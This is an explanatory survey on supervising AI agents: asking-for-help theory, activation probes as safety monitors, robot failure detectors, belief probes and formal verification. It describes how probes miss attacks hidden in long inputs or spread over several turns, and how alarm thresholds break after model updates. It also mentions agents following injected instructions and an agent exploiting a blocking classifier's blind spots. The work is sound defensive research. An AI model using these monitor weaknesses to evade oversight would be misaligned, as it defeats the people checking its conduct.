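An agent that knows when to ask for help could need much less supervision than one trained with DAgger, in which the expert labels every state. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this can work if some mistakes are irreparable. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities, so a 99.9% chance at every step gives a 37% chance of surviving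 1,000 steps.

The agent never observes these probabilities. To learn anything from past answers, it needs similar situations to call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that using the mentor's answer from situation $x'$ in situation $x$ adds at most

$$L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

to the risk at that step, where $L$ is a constant and $\lVert x-x'\rVert$ is the distance between the situations.

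Even with this assumption, an agent must in general either keep asking at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe in a long enough run. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. Each has its own safe action, and an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, $L=1$, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It gets no answer in at least 90% of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. But the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would be certain to avoid it.

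In this example, 10,000 well-placed questions, one per section, would be enough. But the proof can always use smaller sections, as long as the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour is learnable, which rules out such arbitrary variation. Roughly, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough for a limited number of answers to identify it. The agent asks some of its questions at random and learns a policy from the answers. Before taking an action, it checks whether the mentor chose that action in a similar situation it has already asked about. If not, it asks the mentor what to do.

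The agent learns from the mentor's answers, which limits how many mistakes it makes, and it checks whether states are familiar to limit the harm from each mistake. As runs get longer, the agent's chance of surviving approaches the mentor's, and the proportion of steps on which it asks the mentor approaches zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must seek reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in an environment with no resets. In the paper's example, an agent must choose between two unknown actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't learn by trial and error because it gets only one try. Under some earlier theories, an agent that chose badly would count as successful, because nothing it did afterwards could be improved. The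 new analysis compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and makes their own choices, so the wrong choice counts as a loss at every later step.

Their agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and it again asks less and less often. But the guarantee improves very slowly when a situation takes many numbers to describe. With $n$ numbers and $T$ steps, the bound on the proportion of steps with a question shrinks in proportion to

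$$T^{-1/(2n+2)}.$$

After a million steps, ignoring constants, this is 3% for an agent that receives one number, 53% for one that receives ten, and 93% for Fox and colleagues' insulin controller, which receives 96 readings and doses. An agent might need far fewer questions in practice, especially if it started with demonstrations, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

The theory also assumes that the agent observes the full state and measures similarity perfectly. Similarity is hard to define for a coding agent, because commands that differ by one character can carry very different risks.

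The familiar-state rule responds to a change in the environment only if the change is visible in the state. If a patient's glucose reaches levels that the controller has never asked about, the rule makes it ask. If the patient's response to insulin drifts, the readings can look familiar even though the old doses are now wrong, and the rule doesn't make the controller ask. The same is true if the mentor changes their mind, since the proofs assume that the mentor's policy is fixed. An engineer could add an estimate of insulin sensitivity to the state, but each added variable increases the number of questions needed. Letting old answers expire would also work, but the agent would never stop asking questions.

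### Stepping in while the agent acts

An overseer who can take control doesn't have to wait for the agent to ask for help. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly et al., 2019) let a human driver take over whenever the driver judged that the car was getting into trouble, and used those recoveries as training data. The resulting policies drove better than ones trained with DAgger or behaviour cloning, both in simulation and in a real car. The driver also controlled the car while correcting it, whereas with DAgger people have to give the right steering without feeling its effect.

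In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn Atari games for about four hours and blocked actions that would lead to a catastrophe. A classifier trained to copy the person's decisions then took over the blocking. This prevented every catastrophe when catastrophes were easy to recognise. When they were more complex, it prevented only some of them, because the agent found situations that the classifier misjudged. The researchers concluded that their method would need an infeasible amount of human labour in harder environments.

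The time an overseer has to step in depends on how fast errors grow. Suppose the overseer notices a deviation when it reaches 0.1, and the run fails when it reaches 1. The overseer has 47 steps to respond if the deviation grows by 5% a step, but between three and four if it doubles every step. At five actions a second, the rate in the racing game, the slower growth leaves more than nine seconds, while the faster growth leaves about two thirds of a second, which is hardly enough to recognise a problem, let alone choose a correction.

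A coding agent can usually wait for a person, so the main limit is how much that person has to read. The average run of 131,000 tokens mentioned earlier is roughly 98,000 words, which would take six and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer who checks a random tenth of the turns will miss a single harmful one 90% of the time. Letting the agent choose which turns to show would save more time, but it would work only if the agent's measure of what is unfamiliar picks out the dangerous turns.

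## Do monitors of a model's activations still work on longer and unfamiliar inputs?

A person who can't read a whole run could use a probe to find the parts that need reading. A probe uses activations the model already computes, so it can score every token with very little extra computation, and its scores don't depend on the agent's judgement of which steps are dangerous. But developers usually train a probe on short texts and one version of a model, then use it on much longer texts and later versions. In published tests, probes that averaged their scores missed nearly all attacks in very long inputs, while some that scored inputs by their most suspicious passage did well. Retraining the monitored model caused a less visible problem. Alarm thresholds stopped working even when the probes still ranked inputs correctly.

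### How a probe raises an alarm

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. To train a probe, developers run labelled examples through the model and record these activations at one layer, often about halfway through. A linear probe gives token $j$, with activations $x_j$, the score

$$s_j=w\cdot x_j+b.$$

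Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until harmful examples tend to score high and harmless ones low. Developers also need a rule that combines the token scores into one number for the whole text, and a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful texts but causes more false alarms.

The combining rule determines what happens as inputs get longer. Suppose that 200 tokens in a harmful request each score +5 and all other tokens score −1. The mean score for an input of 1,000 tokens, and for one of 900,000, is

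$$\frac{200\times5-800}{1{,}000}=0.2,\qquad \frac{200\times5-899{,}800}{900{,}000}\approx-1.$$

With a threshold of zero, the probe catches the request in the short input but misses the same request in the long one. The mean falls below zero once the input is longer than 1,200 tokens.

Taking the maximum instead gives +5 in both cases, but each extra harmless token adds another chance of a high score by accident. Suppose harmless tokens' scores vary independently around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3. About one harmless token in 32,000 will exceed it. The probe then raises a false alarm on 3% of harmless 1,000-token inputs, but a harmless 900,000-token input contains about 28 such tokens and will almost certainly trigger one. The same effect helps a policy that searches for a reward model's largest error.

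A compromise is to average the scores within short windows and take the highest average. If ten telling tokens are adjacent, a ten-token window covering them still averages +5, while the random variation in harmless windows shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. The reduction is smaller in practice because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores.

### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared these rules on a real product, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their probes read the model's activations to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on about 3,200 examples, none of them long. For the long tests, they placed requests among code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

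Attacks are rare in real traffic, so the researchers chose thresholds by weighting a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The table gives error rates for some of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it read the text and classified it directly.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on short ordinary requests | False alarms on long ordinary requests |
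|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 14% | 99% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11% | 2% | 1.0% | 14% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum after training | 8% | 0% | 1.9% | 44% |
| Attention probe, highest rolling window | 9% | 3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9% | 1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
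| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns how much weight each token deserves as well as how to score it. Its output is a weighted average,

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot y_j}},$$

where $y_j$ is a processed version of the activations, $v$ produces the score and $q$ the weight. This helps less than it might seem to. In the example above, suppose the probe gives each telling token 100 times the weight of any other. The average is then 4.8 in the short input, but still −0.9 in the long one, because 899,800 small weights add up to far more than 200 large ones.

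The rolling-window probe takes this weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It handled long inputs well without being trained on any. Training an attention probe on long inputs worked about equally well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations of million-token inputs don't all fit in the accelerators' memory. The probes that used a plain maximum caught all or nearly all of the long attacks, but some were unusable, including one that raised false alarms on 82% of long ordinary requests.

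Length creates other difficulties besides having to find a short passage in a long text. In some test conversations, the user started with innocent questions and moved towards an attack over several turns. The rolling-window probe missed 26% of these conversations, and Flash missed 14%.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the two kinds of monitor. They used the probe's result when its score was very low or very high and sent the other inputs to a language model. The best combination sent about 8% of inputs to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either monitor alone. Another had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

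### Monitoring what an agent does

The Gemini probes detect misuse by users. An expert can tell whether a prompt asks for a cyberattack by reading it, and can label it before the model does anything. An agent may start to misbehave halfway through a run, and a labeller would have to know what it was doing and sometimes why. Kramár and colleagues monitored only inputs and did not test whether a probe could flag a run partway through. Their results are relevant to agents in one respect, because a long run dilutes an average score whatever the probe is meant to detect. But their miss rates are weak evidence of how often a probe would catch an agent deceiving its user.

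*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) provides more direct evidence. One of its tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent encounters malicious instructions in a tool's output. The probes read the activations of the agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, just before its next action and predicted whether it would go on to follow those instructions. The agent attempted each case up to ten times.

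The probe that ranked attempts best had an AUROC of 0.92. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe example scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, this probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the malicious instructions. With a 10% limit, it caught four.

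A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch few unsafe attempts, because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, including ones that would cause far too many false alarms. A strict limit on false alarms requires a threshold above the scores of nearly all safe attempts, so a few safe attempts with very high scores can push the threshold above the scores of most unsafe ones.

Another probe, which read only the last token before the action, caught about half of the unsafe cases with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10%. But it raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases, because the test cases differed from those Gao used to set the threshold. The test covered one model and one type of attack, with slightly fewer unsafe cases than planned, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

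### False alarms over a long run

If each check in a run has a false-alarm rate $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ harmless steps is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is low for a single check, but over 1,000 steps it gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep that chance at 1%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.001%, and a threshold that strict would miss more real problems.

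Errors in a real run are rarely independent. If one harmless feature, such as a folder of security tests, sets off the probe at every step, the false alarms will be concentrated in a few runs. Gao notes that without independence, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run can lie anywhere between $p$ and $np$. In this example, the range is 0.1% to 100%, so a developer can't work out the rate per run from the rate per step.

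The alternative is to measure whole runs. Developers can record the highest score in each of many harmless runs and set the threshold from those. To be 95% confident that at most a share $\alpha$ of future harmless runs will raise an alarm, they need at least

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

independent harmless runs. This is 59 runs for a limit of 5% and nearly 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. In a second test, with an agent that used a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent groups of harmless runs for setting the threshold, too few even for a limit of 10%. The probe's AUROC was 0.87, but there was no threshold that the data could justify. The formula also assumes that future runs resemble the recorded ones, which was not true in AgentDojo.

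*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39% to 58% of alarms from widely used agent monitors were on safe runs. These figures are for agent monitors in general, so probes might do better or worse. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary use, where unsafe runs are rarer than in test sets. For example, if one run in 1,000 is unsafe, and a monitor catches 90% of unsafe runs and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe ones, about 92% of its alarms will be false. Having a language model check alarms before they reach a person would help, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe.

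### New kinds of input and numerical noise

Even if runs stay short, the inputs may differ from the training examples. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested this on a memory task. The prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, added distracting text and asked which action went with one of the nouns. A probe predicted the correct pairing from the model's activations. When the probe and the model disagreed, the model's answer was probably wrong.

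The researchers changed the vocabulary, the style of the distracting text or the amount of interference without retraining the probe. After any one of these changes, the probe still detected errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models tested. Its average advantage in AUROC was 0.12 on familiar inputs and 0.10 after one change. With two changes at once, the probe was still better on five models but worse on the sixth, where its advantage had been small to begin with.

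This is encouraging, but the task was artificial and the models had at most 7 billion parameters. The comparison also doesn't show that the probe stayed as accurate, since the probe and the model's confidence could both have become less reliable, with the probe still the more reliable of the two.

Activations can also change when the model and prompt stay the same, because computers round numbers differently depending on the number format and how many requests they process together. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026), these rounding differences changed 0.08% of classifications by sentiment and spam probes when the probes read the last token of the prompt, and 2.8% when they read the twentieth token the model generated.

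Most of the increase came from changes in the text. A tiny rounding difference can make the model choose a different word, and everything it writes afterwards may then differ. At the twentieth token, 12.9% of the probes' verdicts changed if the text had diverged, but only 0.15% if it had stayed the same. A coding agent writes thousands of tokens, so two runs of the same task will often diverge, and a probe may rightly give them different verdicts. But Khatri used fairly easy tasks and expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive to noise.

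### After the model has changed

Developers regularly fine-tune their models (train them further on new data) and also compress them to save memory. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data, and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways without changing the probes.

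Compressing a model lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Fine-tuning left the AUROC below 0.70 in about 14% of tests. Across all the updates, probes that detect private data had a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with only 8% for those that detect requests the model should refuse.

Fine-tuning had usually preserved the information about the property but changed how the model represented it, so the old probe's weights no longer matched. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Developers can also repair the old probe without labels. They run the same prompts through the old and new models, learn a mapping from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the old probe to the result. In all 111 damaged cases where Duan tried this, the probe regained at least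 half of what it had lost.

These tests mostly measure ranking, which can stay almost perfect while the alarm stops working. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but many harmless inputs may now exceed the old threshold. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%.

Shire and Kim (2026) describe a very similar case in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then applied 16 public model updates, two of which they also tested on a second set of prompts. The table shows the two most extreme results.

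| Update | False-alarm rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, from base model to instruction-following model | 1.0% → 15.1% | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, from version 0.1 to 0.2 | Fell by about 95% | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first case, the probe became too sensitive, and in the second it caught half as many harmful prompts as before. AUROC hardly changed in either. Across the 18 tests, false alarms at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. None of the 18 would have met Duan's criteria for a damaged probe, which use AUROC. The largest rises in false alarms came from turning base models into ones that follow instructions. In six of the eight updates to models that already followed instructions, the false-alarm rate stayed within a factor of two of its earlier value. Shire and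 Kim also used a different method of reading the prompts with the probes in each group, so the type of update may not be the only reason for the difference.

Safety training may be especially disruptive. When Shire and Kim briefly fine-tuned one model on a safety dataset, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer rose to 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target.

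A developer can correct the false-alarm rate simply by running a saved set of harmless prompts through the updated model and moving the threshold until 1% of them set off the probe. In nine tests, this brought the average false-alarm rate on other prompts to within 2% of its target. Mapping the new activations to the old ones corrected the rate less reliably. With one common way of fitting the map, the rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases.

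Resetting the threshold does not restore a probe's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. After the first update in the table, the probe with a reset threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. To find out how many harmful prompts a probe now misses, a developer has to test it on labelled harmful examples.

Retraining the probe may not fully restore its performance either. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. The score of a probe trained on the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Retraining the probe at every checkpoint recovered only about half of that loss, bringing the score to 0.792. Like refitting a reward model, retraining a probe requires labels that are still correct, and these are harder to get for an agent's conduct than for a user's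 prompt.

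## What can monitors read inside robots and other agents with partial views?

A coding agent leaves a transcript, so a person can check a probe's alarm against the agent's commands and written reasoning. A robot may leave only a record of joint positions, torques and gripper movements. A list of forbidden values would miss most mistakes, because the same movement can be right in one place and wrong a centimetre away. Failure also develops gradually. A robot arm may drift off course for several seconds before it drops a cup, and people can disagree about when the attempt failed. Developers therefore have to define the moment of failure before they can train a probe to predict it.

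### Early warnings in OpenVLA

Vision-language-action (VLA) models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) looked inside OpenVLA, an open 7-billion-parameter model, for signs that it would fail. The model controlled a simulated arm on five tasks, with 100 attempts under each condition. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut its success rate from 57% to 17%.

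Mahato and Ren recorded the activations at each step and fitted two linear probes. The mean-difference probe compares the average activations of failed and successful attempts, $\mu_{\text{fail}}$ and $\mu_{\text{succ}}$, and scores step $t$ by how far its activations $h_t$ lie in the direction of failure:

$$s_t=h_t\cdot\frac{\mu_{\text{fail}}-\mu_{\text{succ}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{fail}}-\mu_{\text{succ}}\rVert}.$$

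The logistic probe learns to distinguish the last 20 steps before a failure from those more than 60 steps before it and from all steps of successful attempts. Automatic rules set the time of failure at the first wrong object, drop or long stall, or at the time limit if none of these occurred.

The table shows how well each probe picked out the steps just before failure from the other steps in failed attempts. The figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the last column, Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image without refitting the probes.

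| Probe | Covered image, layer 8 | Covered image, layer 10 | Covered image, layer 16 | Shifted image, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Logistic | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

They also tried a monitor that ignores activations and instead measures how much the model's actions disagree across small random changes to the image. Its AUROC was 0.50. A third visual change, to the colours, produced no failures, so they could not use it to test any monitor. The lack of failures is odd, because the robot failed 43 times in 100 with unaltered images.

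The score of 0.97 is weak evidence of how well the probe would work in new situations, because the training and test attempts shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The target also changed, from the last 20 steps in training to the last 15 in the test. This mismatch probably matters less, and refitting the probe on the saved activations would remove it.

The best probe would also have given too many warnings in practice. Averaged across thresholds, only about 35% of the steps it flagged were among the last 15. When the threshold was set so that 5% of steps on unaltered images exceeded it, the probe gave 3.3 warnings per attempt on those images. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since many attempts on unaltered images fail.

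### Whether the alarm comes in time

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector that learns from many tasks and monitors tasks it has never seen. It needs to know only whether each training attempt failed, not when. In simulations with three vision-language-action (VLA) models, its average AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.78. The best measure of disagreement among ten sampled actions reached 0.71, and sampling that many actions slowed two of the models by factors of 1.5 and 2.2.

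In the SAFE experiments, disagreement reached 0.65 on OpenVLA alone, well above the chance-level result that Mahato and Ren found. But those experiments tested whether disagreement could identify failed attempts, while Mahato and Ren tested whether it could identify the steps just before the failure within a failed attempt. Disagreement may show that a task is hard for the robot without showing when an attempt is going wrong.

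A detector can also separate failed attempts from successful ones by recognising a failure after it has happened. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore counted only alarms raised by the time of failure. Their probe, VLA-TuG, trains on failed attempts only up to the point of failure, so that it doesn't learn what a robot looks like after dropping something. A language model labelled the failure times from video.

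The table shows the percentage of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A detector that flagged attempts at random from the start would score 20.

| Test tasks | SAFE detector (recurrent version) | VLA-TuG |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, simulated | 65 | 68 |
| New, simulated | 40 | 40 |
| New combinations of familiar elements, simulated | 41 | 47 |
| New skills, simulated | 30 | 39 |
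| New, real robot | 25 | 26 |

Training on the steps before failure helped most with new skills. But both detectors did much worse on unfamiliar tasks and barely beat chance on the real robot.

Podolinsky and colleagues also looked for thresholds that would limit both false alarms and late or missed alarms. The data supported no such threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the limits. Where they found one, both limits held on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks the false-alarm limit held only 40% to 86% of the time. The guarantee for these limits assumes that new attempts resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

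Collecting failures can be expensive, so some monitors learn only from successes. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a measure of how far the activations are from those in the robot's training data with a check on whether successive action chunks agree where they overlap. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to estimate how much of a task remains. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind schedule. For example, if successful attempts take 200 steps on average, 25% of the task should remain at step 150. If the probe estimates that 60% remains, the robot is 35 percentage points behind.

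In simulation, this probe's AUROC for whole attempts was 0.91, against 0.93 for the better SAFE detector, which also trained on 300 failures. The probe's alarms often came late. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it had caught 19% of failures by the midpoint of an attempt and 64% by the end.

On a real robot arm, the average AUROC for telling failed moments from successful ones was 0.78, but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much. A robot can also spill something and still be on schedule. These figures are rough, because each task had 20 attempts and the AUROC for pouring coffee beans was 0.84 when that task was left out of training.

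### Why a partial view calls for a belief

In Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor, three cells look identical, but the goal is east of two of them and west of the other. A policy that used only the current observation would have to act the same way in all three. To do better, a policy must keep information from earlier steps that tells the cells apart. The belief contains everything from the past that could help the policy choose, so a monitor can look for the belief in the network's activations.

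A policy needs only the parts of the belief that affect its reward. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, used reinforcement learning to train networks with memory. Agents whose memory carried more information about the belief earned higher returns. During training, the memory came to carry less information about variables irrelevant to the task.

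A monitor that uses a probe can find only information that the network has kept. An insulin controller is more likely to represent whether the patient has just eaten than whether the patient is about to drive, because eating affects glucose more directly. Yet low glucose is much more dangerous if the patient is about to drive.

### Beliefs in language models

Language models have a similar problem when they predict text, because the next word depends on things the text doesn't state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit (0 or 1). If an observer joins at an unknown point and sees a 1, that digit is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit. The observer should therefore expect a random digit next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with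 probability 1/3. If the next digit is also a 1, it must be the random one, so a 0 will follow.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from processes with three to five hidden states. They calculated the correct belief about the hidden state after each sequence and used linear regression to predict it from the activations. The regression's predictions reproduced the detailed pattern of correct beliefs, and the pattern disappeared when they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different sequences. In one process, many different beliefs imply the same probabilities for the next symbol, but the activations distinguished them. The researchers did not test whether changing the activations would change the transformer's predictions.

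*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six open language models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 20,000 letters from one of 40 artificial processes, most of them designed for the study, so the models had to work out the pattern from the prompt. At the best layer, linear probes explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the correct belief. When the researchers changed the activations at the last ten letters to represent a different belief, the models' predictions moved towards what that belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect.

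A belief also determines the next-letter probabilities, so the intervention may have worked only by changing those probabilities. Balcells and colleagues did not establish whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions. They also chose processes that language models predict well, and some results were weaker in the smallest model.

The evidence from ordinary-looking text is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write 400,000 short documents while a hidden variable with eight values slightly altered the model's activations. The variable kept each value for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to one of two neighbouring values. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter model on the text, and a linear probe on that model explained 49% of the variation in the belief of an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text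 was produced.

A control model reached 41% on the same documents, even though it was trained on text where the variable could jump to any other value. Most of the 49% therefore seems to come from recognising the current value from recent words, and only a little from knowing how the variable moves. This evidence comes from probes, not from interventions on the trained model's activations.

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a small GPT-2 model on more than two million simulated poker hands. A nonlinear probe identified the type of hand a player held, such as a pair, about 98% of the time. With the opponents' cards hidden, its estimates of the player's chance of winning correlated at 0.59 with the simulated chance, explaining about a third of the variation. This evidence is only correlational.

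The basic finding has therefore carried over from tiny transformers to models with billions of parameters, but only for artificial strings of letters. None of these experiments tested for beliefs in a large model working as an agent on a realistic task.

### Plans in game-playing agents

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning helps. For each square, linear probes predicted which direction the agent would next step onto it from, if at all, and which direction it would next push a box off it.

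Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. They became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it more time to compute.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probes' weights to the agent's activations to make it represent the long route, and compared this with adding random numbers of similar size. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route when they changed the last layer's activations.

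| Intervention | Probe weights | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Change a box's path | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The activations therefore helped to determine what the agent did, which a good probe score alone would not show.

There is similar evidence from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, whose network has about 109 million parameters according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), researchers replaced the network's activations for single squares with those from an altered position. Replacing the activations for squares where pieces would land in certain future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move.

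But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned preferences for other moves can override look-ahead in this network. A monitor could therefore read a plan correctly and still mispredict what the agent does. The player also sees the whole board in both games, so these results don't show how agents plan when they must guess hidden facts.

### False beliefs and missing labels

Reading an agent's belief does not show that the belief is true. If a coding agent mistakes a live server for a test machine, an accurate probe will show that the agent believes it is a test machine, and the agent may still delete real data. Finding the mistake requires information from outside the model. For example, if someone has trained a probe to display an insulin controller's estimate of recent food, a patient who has just had lunch could see that the estimate is too low.

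Training that probe requires labels for the hidden state, such as records of what patients ate. Shai et al. and Balcells et al. could calculate the correct beliefs because they knew the exact process behind each sequence, but Shai et al. point out that this calculation becomes intractable for larger processes. Developers could also train a probe in a simulator, which records the hidden state, but the probe would work on the real system only if the activations there were similar enough.

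Plans are easier to label. Bush and colleagues labeled them by recording what the agent did later in the game. This method doesn't work for plans an agent has never carried out, which may include the ones an overseer most wants to catch.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to search large models for beliefs without using labels. The method looks for groups of features whose activations form a simplex, the shape made by all possible probability distributions over a few states. The same shape can appear when each feature merely responds to a different range of one property of the text, so finding it does not prove that the model holds a belief.

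## What can be proved about a controller with continuous actions, and for how long?

Formal verification can prove that a controller will never cause a particular kind of harm, whereas a probe can warn only that a robot will probably fail. The proof requires a mathematical description of both the harm and the environment. For small neural networks that steer vehicles or choose drug doses, software can now find such proofs in anything from under a second to about an hour. Most of them cover only a few seconds of operation, because the calculation loses precision with every step. Some proofs have no time limit, but they require finding a set of safe states that the system never leaves.

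### What a safety proof needs

A safety proof needs a model of the environment, a set of starting states, a controller and a precise statement of which states are unsafe. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the environment and the controller together as

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\delta\big(F(x_t)+B\,u(x_t)+\varepsilon_t\big).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, a list of real numbers, and $u(x_t)$ is the controller's action. $F$ describes how the state changes by itself, $B$ describes which parts of it the action affects, $\varepsilon_t$ is any disturbance within known limits, and $\delta$ is the length of a step. The controller is safe for $T$ steps if no trajectory enters an unsafe state in that time, whatever the starting state and the disturbances.

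In one test problem, a car drives at about 30 metres a second, and another car 79 to 100 metres ahead of it brakes. The state is both cars' positions, speeds and accelerations. A state is unsafe if the gap between the cars is less than 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds. The controller is a network with five layers of 20 units. Akinwande and colleagues' program, CLIPPER, took half a second to prove that this controller stays safe for 50 steps of a tenth of a second. The proof covers infinitely many starting states, which no number of test drives could cover. But it applies to only five seconds of driving, and only if the front car brakes as it does in the model.

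### Shields in a finite world

If there are finitely many states and actions, a computer can work out exactly which actions are safe. Suppose a car is between 0 and 10 squares from a wall and moves at a speed of 0 to 3 squares a step. At each step it can slow down by one, keep its speed or speed up by one, and it then moves that many squares. It crashes if it has to move further than the distance left. This gives 44 states. To compute a shield:

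1. Start with all the states in which the car has not crashed.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead to a crash or to a state already removed.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

In symbols, if $W_k$ is the set of states left after $k$ rounds,

$$W_{k+1}=\{s\in W_k:\ \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } W_k\}.$$

The first round removes speed 2 at distance 0, and speed 3 at distances 0 and 1, because the car crashes from these states even if it brakes. The second round removes speed 3 at distance 2, because braking there leads to speed 2 at distance 0. The third round removes nothing, so 40 states remain. The removed states belong to the losing set, from which nothing can prevent an eventual crash.

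The shield then allows only actions that keep the car in the remaining states. At speed 2 and distance 4, for example, speeding up would bring the car to distance 1 at speed 3. The car would not crash on that step but could no longer avoid crashing on the next, so the shield blocks the action. A rule that blocked only actions that cause a crash immediately would have allowed it. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) stress in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that the mistake that causes a crash may come many steps before it.

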